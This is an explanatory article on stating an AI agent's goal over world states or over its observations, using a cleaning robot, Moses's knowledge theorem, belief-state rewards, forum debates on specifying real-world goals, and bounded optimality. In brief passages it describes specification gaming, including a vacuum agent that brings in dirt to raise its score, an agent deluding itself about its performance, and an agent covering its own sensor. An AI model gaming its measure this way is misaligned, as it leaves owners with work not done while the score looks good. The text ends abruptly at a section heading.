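# Stating an agent's goal as a function of what it observes, and what this does for algorithm design

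## Agents, observations and goals

In artificial intelligence, an *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or the controller of an oil refinery. Someone who designs an agent for a task has to write an algorithm that turns observations into actions. To tell whether one algorithm is better than another, the designer also needs to define success. Computer scientists call a mathematical definition of success a *specification*. It may divide all behaviour into success and failure, or it may grade behaviour with numbers.

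People mostly care about the condition of the world, but an agent has only its observations to go on. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot cares whether the floor is clean, while the robot's algorithm has to run on readings from a dirt sensor that makes mistakes. Work on connecting goals with observations goes back decades and draws on decision theory, control engineering, program verification and machine learning.

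### The parts of the model

A compact set of definitions comes from Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). It has worn well: *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a roadmap for self-evolving agents, still cites the pair when it defines agents and environments. The *environment* is the world the agent acts in, and its *state* at a given moment is its full condition. Time runs in steps, and each step goes like this:

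1. The environment is in state $X(t)$. A perceptual filter $f_p$ turns that state into an *observation*, $O(t) = f_p(X(t))$.
2. The agent function $f$ takes the whole sequence of observations up to that moment, $O^t$, and returns an action, $A(t) = f(O^t)$.
3. A transition function $f_e$ takes the action and the current state and returns the next state, $X(t+1) = f_e(A(t), X(t))$.

The initial state, the environment's two functions and the agent function $f$ together determine every later state. The agent receives information about the state $X(t)$ only through the filter. If the filter maps two states to the same observation, the agent cannot respond to them differently based on that observation.

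In most later work, the agent function takes as input the *history*, which is the sequence of observations and actions so far. Russell and Subramanian could leave out the actions because their agent is deterministic, so its past observations determine its past actions. This doesn't hold for an agent that randomizes, so *Darwin Mobile Agent* defines an agent as a function from histories to probability distributions over actions. Such a function, deterministic or not, is called a *policy*.

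Suppose the cleaning robot's floor starts out clean or dirty, with probability 0.5 each. The sensor reads "clean" with probability 0.9 if the floor is clean and 0.2 if it is dirty, and otherwise reads "dirty". After each reading, the robot can wait or vacuum, which may clean a dirty floor. Russell and Subramanian's filter cannot represent this sensor directly, because it always returns the same observation for the same environment state. They handle uncertainty by giving the designer a set of environments, each with a probability. For a single reading, the set contains one environment for each combination of floor state and reading.

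A more direct remedy is to make the filter probabilistic. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe an office robot that checks a mailbox. When the robot is in the mailroom, its sensor reports mail with probability 0.92 if mail is there and 0.05 if the box is empty. The dirt sensor works the same way, with different probabilities. The cleaning robot falls between two extremes that Boutilier and colleagues also describe. At one extreme, the observation is the state, so the agent has complete information. At the other, the agent receives the same observation at every step, so it learns nothing and might as well follow a list of actions drawn up in advance.

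So far the model has no goal in it. Russell and Subramanian add one with a *utility function* $U$, which takes a complete sequence of states and returns a number. The value of an agent function in an environment is the utility of the state sequence it brings about. If the designer has several possible environments $E$ with probabilities $p(E)$, the value is the average:

$$V(f) = \sum_{E} p(E)\, V(f, E)$$

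They describe the utility function as "external to the agent and its environment". It defines the designer's problem, and the agent doesn't need to represent it. (They were interested in the best program that a given machine can run, a standard they call bounded optimality.) For example, Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, treat a pocket calculator's square-root key as a very simple agent that performs well without explicit knowledge of the measure by which people judge it.

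A *reward* is a number given at each step, and designers usually build a utility function by adding up the rewards. Boutilier and colleagues give their office robot a reward of 10 in every state where no mail is waiting and the robot carries none. In one of their six-state sequences, this condition holds at the start, fails when mail arrives, and holds again once the robot has delivered it, so the rewards add up to 20. If every action except staying put subtracts 1, the total drops to 16. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which keeps the sum finite when the agent runs forever.

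For the cleaning robot, the intended goal in words is that the floor is clean at the end of the shift. Let the shift last $T$ steps and write $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ for the states of the floor. In symbols the goal is then

$$U(s_0, \ldots, s_T) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_T = \text{clean} \\ 0 & \text{if } s_T = \text{dirty} \end{cases}$$

### Three places to define a goal

This formula defines the robot's goal in terms of the state of the world. The designer could instead define success by what the owner sees when inspecting the floor, or by what the robot's own sensor reads.

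| Goal defined on | The robot succeeds if, at the end of the shift | Who has the information to check it |
|---|---|---|
| States of the world | the floor is clean | possibly nobody |
| The designer's observations | the owner looks and sees no dirt | the owner |
| The agent's observations | the sensor reads "clean" | the robot |

One of the three goals can easily be met while another is not. If there is dirt under the sofa, the goal on states is not met, but the owner is still content. A sensor misreading can leave the owner dissatisfied even though the robot's own goal is fully met.

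The argument for defining goals on states is that people usually care about states. Boutilier and colleagues judge performance on the sequence of states and actions, "independent of the agent's particular view of the system", but define policies on the observable history because that is all the agent has. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* also argues that an agent judged by its own opinion of its performance could achieve perfection by deluding itself.

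Russell and Norvig's 1995 edition has "outside observers" set the standard of success, which already leans towards defining goals by what the designer observes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a definition while studying the claim that maximizing a sum of rewards can capture every goal. It separates two versions of the claim. With *subjective goals*, the preferences apply to the agent's own histories, and the agent can compute the reward from what it observes. With *objective goals*, the preferences apply to histories of what the designer observes, and the designer sends the agent a reward signal. The designer may observe more than the agent does, and may also observe the agent's actions. The distinction matters in practice because an owner who scores a robot's work by hand bases the score on the owner's observations.

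After deciding what the goal is a function of, the designer must still convey it to the agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore treats the designer, the agent and the environment as separate. The designer's preferences over outcomes are a function $r^*$. These preferences are complex and hard to write down exactly, so the agent optimizes a proxy $\hat r$ that approximates them.

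*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) places the goal in the agent's input. Legg and Hutter were working on a different problem, how to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals across a very wide range of environments. Building the goal into the agent would have limited each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in language would have demanded too much of the agent, since even a dog or a cat can't follow such an explanation. So they added an input channel with a very simple meaning, a number for how good the current situation is. Each perception then consists of an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the four possible perceptions are (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0), (hot, 0.3) and (roasting, 0.0). The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as it can, but what this requires depends on when the environment gives reward.

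In Russell and Subramanian's model, a designer can change the utility function without changing the environment, and the agent may receive no sign of the change. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment generates the rewards, so a new goal requires a new environment. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a later version of that framework, keeps this arrangement. This arrangement helps with algorithm design because the agent receives its score as it acts and can learn from it. A cleaning robot with Russell and Subramanian's utility function receives dirt readings but no score.

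Yet the two models differ less than they appear to. Legg and Hutter concede that, "strictly speaking, reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment." They think the most accurate framework would have a separate goal system that reads the state and rewards the agent accordingly, but they fold this system into the environment because that suffices for their purpose. If it is kept separate, the goal system does much the same job as a utility function on states, computed step by step and fed into the agent's input. Somebody still has to build a device that reads the state of the floor and turns it into a number, and if the only such device is the unreliable dirt sensor, the reward will be as unreliable as the sensor.

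The objection about language is weaker now that *Darwin Mobile Agent* allows the designer to put an instruction in ordinary words into the observation. A reward function on observation histories then also depends on the instruction, so a single agent can serve many goals. This settles how the agent receives the instruction, but the reward function still has to determine which histories fulfil each instruction.

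### One verdict on every history

A specification is formal when it assigns one value to every possible history. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) defines a specification as a function that returns true or false for each trajectory, meaning each course of events the agent can bring about. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards, the task is then to find a policy that makes "true" as probable as possible. The value can also be a number. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), the reward for a whole trajectory may be 1 for success and 0 for failure, or it may be the number of times the agent satisfied the specification along the way.

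The word "every" makes the robot's utility function strict. If the floor stays spotless for eight hours and someone walks in with muddy boots at the last minute, the function returns 0. An owner might find that harsh, but any two people who apply the function to the same sequence of states will get the same result. A goal can be formal in this sense and still be the wrong one. The agent may also be unable to evaluate it, as here, where the robot never receives the sequence of states that its utility function takes as input.

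Sorting a list is a task where none of this causes trouble. The program observes a list of numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and its action is to output a list $y_1, \ldots, y_n$. The output is correct if two conditions hold:

- $y_i \le y_{i+1}$ for every $i$ from 1 to $n-1$;
- every number occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input.

The second condition is easy to forget, but without it a program that always outputs a row of zeros would pass. The two conditions together make the specification complete. For the input (3, 1, 2), the output (1, 2, 3) is correct and (1, 1, 1) is not, and the same check works for a list of a million numbers. The check uses only the program's input and output, so the sensor problem does not arise.

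Russell and Norvig use the example of a calculator that computes square roots. The right output for a positive number $x$ is a positive $z$ whose square equals $x$, to about fifteen decimal places. The designer can write this specification without computing any square roots, and a program of a few lines can then meet it using Newton's method, which repeatedly improves an initial guess. So the specification can be far shorter than a table of right answers, and it leaves the designer free to choose the method.

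A formal language for stating tasks is not enough to specify an instruction such as "keep the room tidy", because it builds long statements out of short ones whose meaning must already be defined. In the language that *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) uses, every basic predicate comes with a function that returns true or false for each state. For sorting, the basic predicate is "less than or equal to", which any computer can evaluate. For "tidy", somebody would have to supply a function that returns true or false for each arrangement of books, cables and coffee cups.

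Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot whose duties include tidying a laboratory. The laboratory's tidiness is a number from 0 to 4. The robot's tidying action raises it by one, and an event called "Mess" lowers it by one. This defines the planning problem exactly, and an algorithm can work with it. But the model has no rule for computing the number from a photograph of the laboratory, so the number stands in for a judgement that people make outside the model.

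A designer can instead replace "tidy" with something measurable. For a vacuum cleaner, Russell and Norvig propose the amount of dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift. That measure is formal, but a clever agent can score well on it by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and cleaning it up. They add that people want to measure how clean the floor is, which is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. The later edition suggests one point for each clean square at each time step, which removes the incentive to import dirt. Even so, an agent that does a mediocre job all day can earn the same score as one that cleans energetically and takes long breaks, and the word "tidy" doesn't determine whether the owner would value them equally.

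Like the sorting specification, each of these measures assigns one verdict to every history. But unlike the two conditions for sorting, any formula for tidiness leaves room for disagreement about whether it matches what the owner meant.

The cleaning robot example avoids that argument by stipulating that the floor has exactly two states, "clean" and "dirty". It doesn't need to define what makes a floor clean, just as the office model doesn't need to define what makes a laboratory a 3. The robot's remaining obstacle is that its utility function depends on $s_T$, while its policy has to use sensor readings.

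## Why a goal has to be tied to what the agent observes

A policy maps each history to an action. Suppose the robot has the same history in two situations, one where the floor is clean and one where it is dirty but the sensor has misread it. The policy receives the same input in both, so it returns the same action. The robot therefore can't respond to the dirt, however much it matters to the owner. This is true of every policy, so better programming can't fix it. A robot that randomizes may happen to act differently in the two situations, but the probabilities of its actions are the same in both.

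The argument concerns whole histories, and a history can distinguish situations that currently look the same. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe an agent in a row of four squares. It can recognize its goal, the third square, but the other three look identical, and it is equally likely to start in any of them. Its "east" action moves it one square east with probability 0.9 and one square west otherwise, and it stays put if a wall blocks the move. If the agent goes east once and doesn't find the goal, the probabilities of squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second failure they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent observes the same thing after both moves, but if it has memory, it now has good reason to turn round, because it is probably in square 4, east of the goal. Without memory, it would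 have to follow the same rule in all three squares.

### From conditions on the world to conditions on information

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, turns the same-history argument into a theorem. Two moments are *indistinguishable* to an agent if its local information, such as its history, is the same at both. The agent *knows* a fact at some moment if the fact is true at every moment indistinguishable to the agent from that one. An outside observer applies this definition, so the agent doesn't have to compute or understand anything. An action is *conscious* if the agent's local information determines whether the agent takes it, as it does under a deterministic policy. The theorem is that if a fact is a necessary condition for a conscious action, then so is the agent's knowledge of that fact.

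To prove this, suppose the agent takes the action at some moment without knowing the fact. Then there is another moment, indistinguishable to the agent, at which the fact is false. Because the action is conscious, the agent takes it at that moment too, so the fact is not a necessary condition for the action.

Moses gives the example of a bank whose cash machines may pay only customers with good credit. This rule is about accounts and doesn't mention the machine's information. But when a machine loses its connection to the bank, it has to turn away even Alice, who has plenty of money. If it paid her, it would also pay a customer with an empty account, because it has the same information in both cases.

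Now suppose the cleaning robot may return to its dock only if the floor is clean. The sensor reads "clean" on a dirty floor one time in five, and vacuuming may fail, so every series of readings is compatible with a dirty floor. The robot therefore never knows, in Moses's sense, that the floor is clean, and it can follow the rule only by never docking.

What an agent can conclude from an observation depends on the rest of the system. In another of Moses's examples, Agent 1 has to print the largest number held by any agent in a network, and nothing else. Its own number is 75, and it receives a message that Agent 2's number is 100. If Agent 3 might hold 150, Agent 1 cannot print 100 yet. But if the agents are in a line and each passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received from further down, Agent 1 can print 100 as soon as it receives the message. Agent 1 can also learn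 from not receiving a message. Suppose messages take one clock cycle, agents forward every new maximum, and Agent 1 knows that no agent is more than three links away. If it receives nothing more by time 3, it knows that 100 is the largest number.

Much earlier, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, had given essentially the same definition for a single variable inside a machine. A variable $x$ *carries the information that* $p$, in a world state $s$, if $p$ is true in every world state where $x$ has the value it has in $s$. They write this as $K(x, p)$. They then define goals in terms of information. They assume one fixed top-level goal, which they call $N$ for "Nirvana", and a variable has the goal $p$ if it carries the information that $p$ implies $N$:

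$$G(x, p) = K(x,\; p \rightarrow N)$$

A variable has a goal when its value carries the information that achieving the goal would be enough to achieve the top-level goal, $N$. Under this definition, every variable has every impossible goal, because an impossible condition implies anything. Kaelbling and Rosenschein acknowledge this in a footnote and set such goals aside. $N$ can be a condition of the outside world, but the machine can have a useful goal that serves $N$ only if it has a variable whose values correlate with the world in the right way.

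Under this definition, goals and information are duals, meaning that information passes from a specific condition to the general one it implies, while goals pass the other way. Suppose a variable carries the information that holding a sandwich implies having food. If it also carries the information that the agent is holding a sandwich, it carries the information that the agent has food. If instead it has the goal of having food, it also has the goal of holding a sandwich, because holding a sandwich implies everything that having food implies.

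Kaelbling and Rosenschein make the same point with a hungry agent that has a sandwich in the right drawer and an apple in the left. One of the agent's variables carries all this information. The agent computes a second variable from it, which has the same value whether or not there is an apple. A designer can equally describe the second variable as having lost the information that the left drawer is a way to find food, or as a commitment to the subgoal of opening the right drawer.

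These definitions are most useful for goals that change while the agent runs, because the agent has to compute them from its current information. Gapps, the pair's compiler, turns goals and rules for reducing them into programs. A goal that never changes is, in their words, "nothing more than a specification", and attributing it to the agent is somewhat superfluous. Russell and Subramanian similarly treat the utility function as defining the designer's problem.

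Neither Moses's definition nor this one allows for degrees. A "clean" reading doesn't carry the information that the floor is clean, since a dirty floor can produce it too. But the reading is still useful to the robot, and the designer needs probabilities to express how useful.

### Turning a goal on states into a goal on histories

Fix a model, which means a probability for each initial state, each effect of an action and each sensor reading. Write $s$ for the whole course of states, $h$ for the complete history at the end of the shift, and $\pi$ for the policy. The value of the policy is its expected utility:

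$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} \sum_{s} P(s, h \mid \pi)\, U(s)$$

The joint probability splits into $P(h \mid \pi)\,P(s \mid h)$. The second factor doesn't depend on the policy, because a policy affects the world only through its actions, and the history already contains those. Collecting the terms for each history gives

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, u(h), \qquad \text{where } u(h) = E[U(s) \mid h]$$

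The new function $u$ takes only histories as input and gives every policy the same value as $U$. A designer who starts with a model and a goal defined on states can therefore always replace that goal with one defined on histories.

For the cleaning robot, $U$ is 1 if the floor ends up clean and 0 otherwise, so $u(h)$ is the probability that the floor is clean at the end, given the history. Take the shortest possible shift, with one reading and no vacuuming. With the starting probability of 0.5 and the sensor's rates of 0.9 and 0.2 for a "clean" reading, Bayes' rule gives

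$$u(\text{“clean”}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

$$u(\text{“dirty”}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.05}{0.45} \approx 0.11$$

If the robot takes two readings of an unchanged floor, and the sensor's errors are independent, $u$ is 0.95 after two "clean" readings and 0.36 after one "clean" and one "dirty", in either order. The last reading isn't enough to compute $u$, because $u$ is 0.11 after a single "dirty" reading but 0.36 after a "dirty" that follows a "clean".

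Kaelbling and colleagues do the same thing with rewards at each step. They summarize the history in a *belief state* $b$, which gives each state $s$ a probability $b(s)$, and they average the reward $R(s, a)$ for taking action $a$ over those probabilities:

$$\rho(b, a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, R(s, a)$$

They admit that this looks strange, since the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world, so its beliefs match the true probabilities, and the reward averaged over them is the true expected reward. This is a good answer as long as the model is correct.

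*Utility versus Reward function*, a post on an AI alignment forum, proves that for an agent with a fixed number of steps, any utility function on worlds can be translated into an equivalent reward function on histories, and vice versa. For agents that run forever, the post's method of translating utility into reward can fail. The method computes rewards from the expected utility of a fixed reference policy. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent only ever takes one action and 0 if it ever takes the other. If the reference policy is certain to take the bad action eventually, its expected utility is always 0 and so is every reward, although a policy with utility 1 exists. The function $u$ avoids this problem because it scores complete histories. But both translations require exact probabilities, which the post assumes are available only to a "logically omniscient" agent, one that knows every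 logical consequence of what it knows.

### Two robots that behave alike

Suppose one cleaning robot stores the utility function on floors and the model, and uses them to compute the expected utility of each policy. Another stores a table of $u(h)$, with no reference to floors in its program. Each policy gets the same value from both robots, so if they break ties in the same way, they take the same action after every history, and their owner could never tell them apart by watching them. Yet the table, read as a goal in its own right, gives a "clean" reading 0.82 points even when the carpet is covered in mud.

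*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an algorithm that recovers a world model from an agent's policy, with an error bound that tightens as the agent fails less often and can achieve longer sequences of goals. The bound is trivial for an agent that manages only one goal at a time, and the cleaning robot has only one goal. Even if the owner found traces of a model of floors in the robot's behaviour, they wouldn't show that its goal is about floors, because a designer may have used an excellent model of floors to fill in the table.

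Other results are less encouraging for the owner. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if the agent isn't competent across a suitable set of goals, one can construct a false model under which the same policy still performs acceptably. Such a model "merely rationalizes the observed behavior". In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model does guide the agent, and ask how well an observer can predict what the agent will do in a new environment. They derive bounds on that behaviour, which set a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone.

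The two robots can differ when conditions change. Suppose the owner fits a better sensor that reads "clean" on a dirty floor only one time in fifty, and updates the model to match. For the robot with the utility function, a "clean" reading is now worth 0.98. The other robot's table still lists 0.82, so somebody has to compute a new table.

### Do goals about the world exist?

Some people go much further and conclude that every goal is really about observations. The forum post *Locality of goals* sorts goals by how far from a system one must look to check them. "My sensor reaches the number 23" is very local, keeping the room at 23 °C is less local, and preventing all deaths from cancer is not local at all. A commenter objects that "There aren't actually any 'environment' goals", because a system can only ever check its own inputs, internal state and outputs. On this view, a goal about the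 environment is shorthand for a goal about those three taken together.

This is right about checking, but a goal can guide choices without being checkable. The robot with the utility function never finds out whether the floor is clean at the end of the shift, but it can still calculate that vacuuming after a "dirty" reading makes a clean floor more likely, and vacuum for that reason. The better sensor also counts against the commenter, because it changed the value of a "clean" reading from 0.82 to 0.98 while the utility function stayed the same. If the robot's real goal were $u$, every sensor upgrade would give it a new goal, which is odd when the owner has wanted a clean floor all along. Designers usually care about states, and a state-based goal lets them specify what they want once and then derive the value of each reading for each sensor.

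*Locality of goals* discusses at length the philosopher Daniel Dennett's treatment of thermostats, which suggests that whether a goal is about something specific depends on the system. A simple thermostat could also control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if attached to different devices, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. If it gained a camera, a position sensor and some general reasoning ability, it would work in fewer and fewer settings. Dennett argues that at some point it becomes reasonable to say its goals are about the temperature of this particular room.

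A defender of the strong claim can still reasonably reply that the robot depends on its model to connect its utility function to what it observes, so the model has to be right. A goal stated on observations would make that connection directly. Suppose the sensor jams and reads "clean" whatever the state of the floor. After five such readings of an unchanged floor, the robot computes a probability of 0.9995 that the floor is clean. The true probability is still 0.5, because a jammed sensor provides no evidence. The robot therefore leaves any dirt in place, even though there is nothing wrong with its goal.

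A designer who thinks of this fault can put it in the model. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the sensor jammed before the first reading, five "clean" readings give a probability of 0.98. But the designer won't think of every fault. In Moses's example of a bed lamp, a switch in the "on" position "knows" that the lamp is lit only if bulbs never burn out. Whether it "knows" depends entirely on which courses of events are possible, which the switch cannot detect.

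Someone also has to determine the error rates in the model. The manufacturer could do this by testing the sensor on floors that somebody has inspected. If the robot has to learn the rates on the job and nobody ever tells it whether the floor was clean, proven lower bounds limit how well any algorithm can do. Linking observations to the goal is even harder if the agent can cover its own sensor, or if people care about things that don't appear in the pictures they see, as in the forum post *The Pointers Problem*.

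So the strong claim is wrong about how designers may define goals, but nearly right about how goals affect choices, because a goal defined on states affects the agent's actions only through $u(h)$.

### Can anyone specify a goal about the real world in advance?

The derivation of $u$ started from a utility function on states, which was easy to write for the cleaning robot because the example allows only two kinds of floor. *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, a question on the same forum, expresses doubt that anyone can write one for real states of affairs. It describes a very intelligent machine with a utility function that is 1 if you have coffee and 0 if you don't. Writers on AI risk often warn that such a simple goal would end in disaster, but the questioner asks what work it would take to install it.

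The questioner doesn't see how anyone would begin to define "having coffee" by the positions and properties of atoms, and compares it to defining "cat" by the properties of pixels in order to build an image recognizer. Nobody attempts that, and anyone who could do it wouldn't need the recognizer. Teaching the machine English and then asking for coffee requires first giving it the goal of turning English requests into formal utility functions and maximizing them, which looks much harder to formalize than having coffee. Teaching it formal logic first has the same problem, and someone still has to write "I have coffee" in logic.

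The questioner argues that a person who single-mindedly pursues coffee would not show that we can specify a formal utility function for getting coffee. That person would either have to formalize the goal, which brings the problem back, or rely on an intuitive sense of what having coffee means, which leaves the utility function unspecified.

The remaining proposal is to let the machine try things and tell it each time whether you have coffee. This seems to involve a pre-specified utility function, though the questioner sets it aside for lacking one. "Maximize the trainer's approval" is a utility function that a designer can write down in advance, and it is a function of what the machine observes. The questioner later calls it the obvious choice for someone who just wants to build an AI. But nobody in the discussion can write down a formal definition of coffee in terms of the world.

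The questioner allows an exception for formal systems, such as Go and chess. The rules of Go define winning for every finished game, and a Go program receives the exact position on the board. One commenter points out that AlphaGo finds winning moves although it probably has no idea what Go is. Another largely agrees with the questioner and thinks most of the difficulty of AI alignment lies in arriving at formal preferences about the real world. This commenter links the difficulty to the *ontology identification problem*, which is how to find what the terms of a goal correspond to in a machine's own model. A third suggests avoiding the problem through *indirect normativity*, which means specifying a procedure that would work out what people want rather than specifying those wants directly, but concedes that the proposal cited as an example doesn't work.

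Nobody has a method for writing a formal definition of having coffee, though none of this proves that one is impossible. The later forum post *agi will have learnt utility functions* reaches a similar view, that building in a utility function over arbitrary world states is "incredibly difficult or impossible" once the goal and the environment are complex enough. The post instead proposes a learned function $u_\theta(x)$, whose parameters $\theta$ a training process adjusts. Such a function is formal in the sense that it returns a number for every input. But nobody chose those numbers in advance, and proving that an agent maximizes them would not prove that anyone gets coffee.

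*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* offers another argument against physical definitions. It rejects "reductive utility", the view that a rational agent's utility is a computable function of complete physical configurations of the universe. If that argument is right, a goal about coffee doesn't require the designer to define coffee in terms of atoms. The designer would still need to define the goal on some other set of states, and would need a model that connects those states to the machine's observations.

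## How a formal goal guides the design of an algorithm

Many tasks already have an exact goal, which is very useful to designers, although nobody knows how to write a goal like "having coffee" as a formula. A sorting program, for example, must output the same numbers it was given, arranged so that no number is larger than the next. Anyone can run the program on a list and check the result against these two conditions without knowing how the program works.

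The conditions also suggest a program. A pair of numbers is *inverted* if the larger one comes first. The list (3, 1, 2) has two inverted pairs, 3 with 1 and 3 with 2. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order removes exactly one inverted pair, so the number of inverted pairs measures progress. Swapping 3 and 1 gives (1, 3, 2), which has one inverted pair, and then swapping 3 and 2 gives (1, 2, 3), which has none.

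Tests can only cover some lists, but the designer can prove that this program works on all of them. Every swap lowers the count, so the program must stop. It stops only when no neighbours are in the wrong order, which is the first condition, and swapping never adds or removes a number, which takes care of the second. (For some kinds of goal, a computer can derive the program from logical rules.)

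If the designer also cares about speed, the goal defines an optimum. A comparison of two different numbers has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four cases. Three different numbers can arrive in six orders, so no program that sorts by comparing pairs can always sort them with two comparisons. For a million numbers, the same argument gives a minimum of about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Sorting them by swapping neighbours can take about 500 billion swaps, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, needs fewer than 20 million comparisons, so a designer who finds it knows that no other method that compares pairs can do much better in the worst case.

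### Measuring the distance from the optimum

An algorithm that has to learn will make mistakes on the way, so designers measure how far it falls short. *Regret* is the difference between the total reward of the best fixed choice and the total reward the algorithm collects. If $r_t(a)$ is the reward that choice $a$ would earn in round $t$, and $a_t$ is the algorithm's choice, the regret after $T$ rounds is

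$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)$$

Suppose the cleaning robot has two routes. Route A leaves the floor clean on 70% of nights and route B on 50%, and the owner reports the result each morning. The robot tries each route for 50 nights and then sticks with the one that did better. If that is A, the robot ends up with about 10 fewer clean floors than if it had always used A. The loss doesn't grow after that, so the average regret per night shrinks towards zero. But there is about a 2% chance that B does better in the trial, and then the robot loses another 0.2 clean floors a night forever. A designer who wants the average regret to vanish for certain has to make the robot keep trying the other route, but less and less often.

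*PAC-learnability* is about how many examples a learner needs. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A class of rules is PAC-learnable if there is an algorithm that does the following for any error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ the designer chooses: with probability at least $1-\delta$, it returns a rule within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule in the class, using a number of examples that the designer can bound in advance, whatever the distribution of the examples. (This is the "agnostic" version, which doesn't assume that any rule in the class is perfect.) If the class $H$ is finite, it is enough to pick the rule with the fewest errors on

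$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

independent examples. For 1,000 candidate rules, an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.01, that comes to about 9,800 examples.

Both measures compare the algorithm with the best alternative in some set, so if every route and every rule is poor, an algorithm can have almost no regret and still leave the floor dirty.

### The best program for a given machine

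The choice of alternatives is the main subject of Russell and Subramanian. They call an agent *perfectly rational* if its agent function has the highest expected utility of all agent functions:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_f V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of possible environments with their probabilities. The trouble is that "all agent functions" includes functions that no machine can compute in time. A chess program that searches every line to the end would choose the right move, but it would lose on the clock long before finding it. So they define a second standard that depends on the machine $M$. An agent is *bounded optimal* if its program is the best of all the programs $\mathcal{L}_M$ that the machine can run:

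$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can run only finitely many different programs, so at least one must have the best expected score at tournament chess. Nobody knows which one, but the best expected score is a standard that some program meets, unlike perfect rationality.

To build a bounded-optimal agent, Russell and Subramanian specify the environment and the utility function, then the class of machines. Next, they propose a way to construct the program and prove that the resulting program is bounded-optimal.

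Their small example has three rules for choosing an action. A rule's quality is the expected utility of the action it recommends. The first rule takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. A signal announces the deadline, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 seconds. The machine runs rules one after another. When the deadline arrives or the rules run out, it takes the action that the highest-quality completed rule recommends. If it has completed none, it gets zero utility.

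If the machine runs all three in order, the first rule finishes at 2 seconds and the second at 7. The third would finish at 14, which is always too late. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the sequence is worth

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

On its own, the highest-quality rule is worth $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, because it usually runs out of time. The 5-second rule is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, the same as the sequence, so running several rules here is no better than running the best one alone. But if the 2-second rule had quality 0.3, the sequence would be worth 0.30 and no single rule would be worth more than 0.25.

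The form of the utility function determines what kind of program to look for. Russell and Subramanian prove that if the designer knows the deadline exactly, it is always optimal to run a single rule, the best one that finishes in time. A single rule is also optimal if there is no deadline but every second reduces utility by a fixed amount. A sequence of rules can be better than a single rule only when the deadline is uncertain.

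The exact goal also makes the search for a sequence manageable. If a worse rule comes straight after a better one, removing the worse rule never lowers the value, so the designer only has to consider sequences in which quality increases. With 40 rules, that still leaves about a trillion sequences, but the value of a sequence splits into parts that an algorithm can compute once and store in a table. If the rules have run times from 1 to 40 seconds, filling in the table takes roughly a million steps.

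Russell and Subramanian tried this on a simulated mail sorter, which must read the zip code on each letter before the next one arrives. The rules were 40 neural networks, and slower networks were more accurate. At the best letter rate, about six a minute, the optimal sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. This advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

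A faster machine can make up for the designer not knowing the distribution of deadlines. A universal program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. With the original three rules, it runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the 2-second rule for both the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, and then the 7-second rule. On a machine four times as fast, an action of quality 0.2 is ready after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The optimal sequence on the slower machine needs 2 seconds to reach 0.2 and 7 seconds to reach 0.5. The universal program on the faster machine therefore does at least as well for every deadline, and better for most.

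In practice, the designer must also learn the rules and their qualities from examples. Suppose each learned rule is within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule with the same run time, and each quality estimate is within $\varepsilon_q$ of the truth. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program then falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most $\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q$. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence and underrate the best one. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon_q = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.07. PAC guarantees for the parts therefore give a guarantee for the whole agent, but only if future episodes come from the same distribution as the training examples.

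### Computing a policy from rewards

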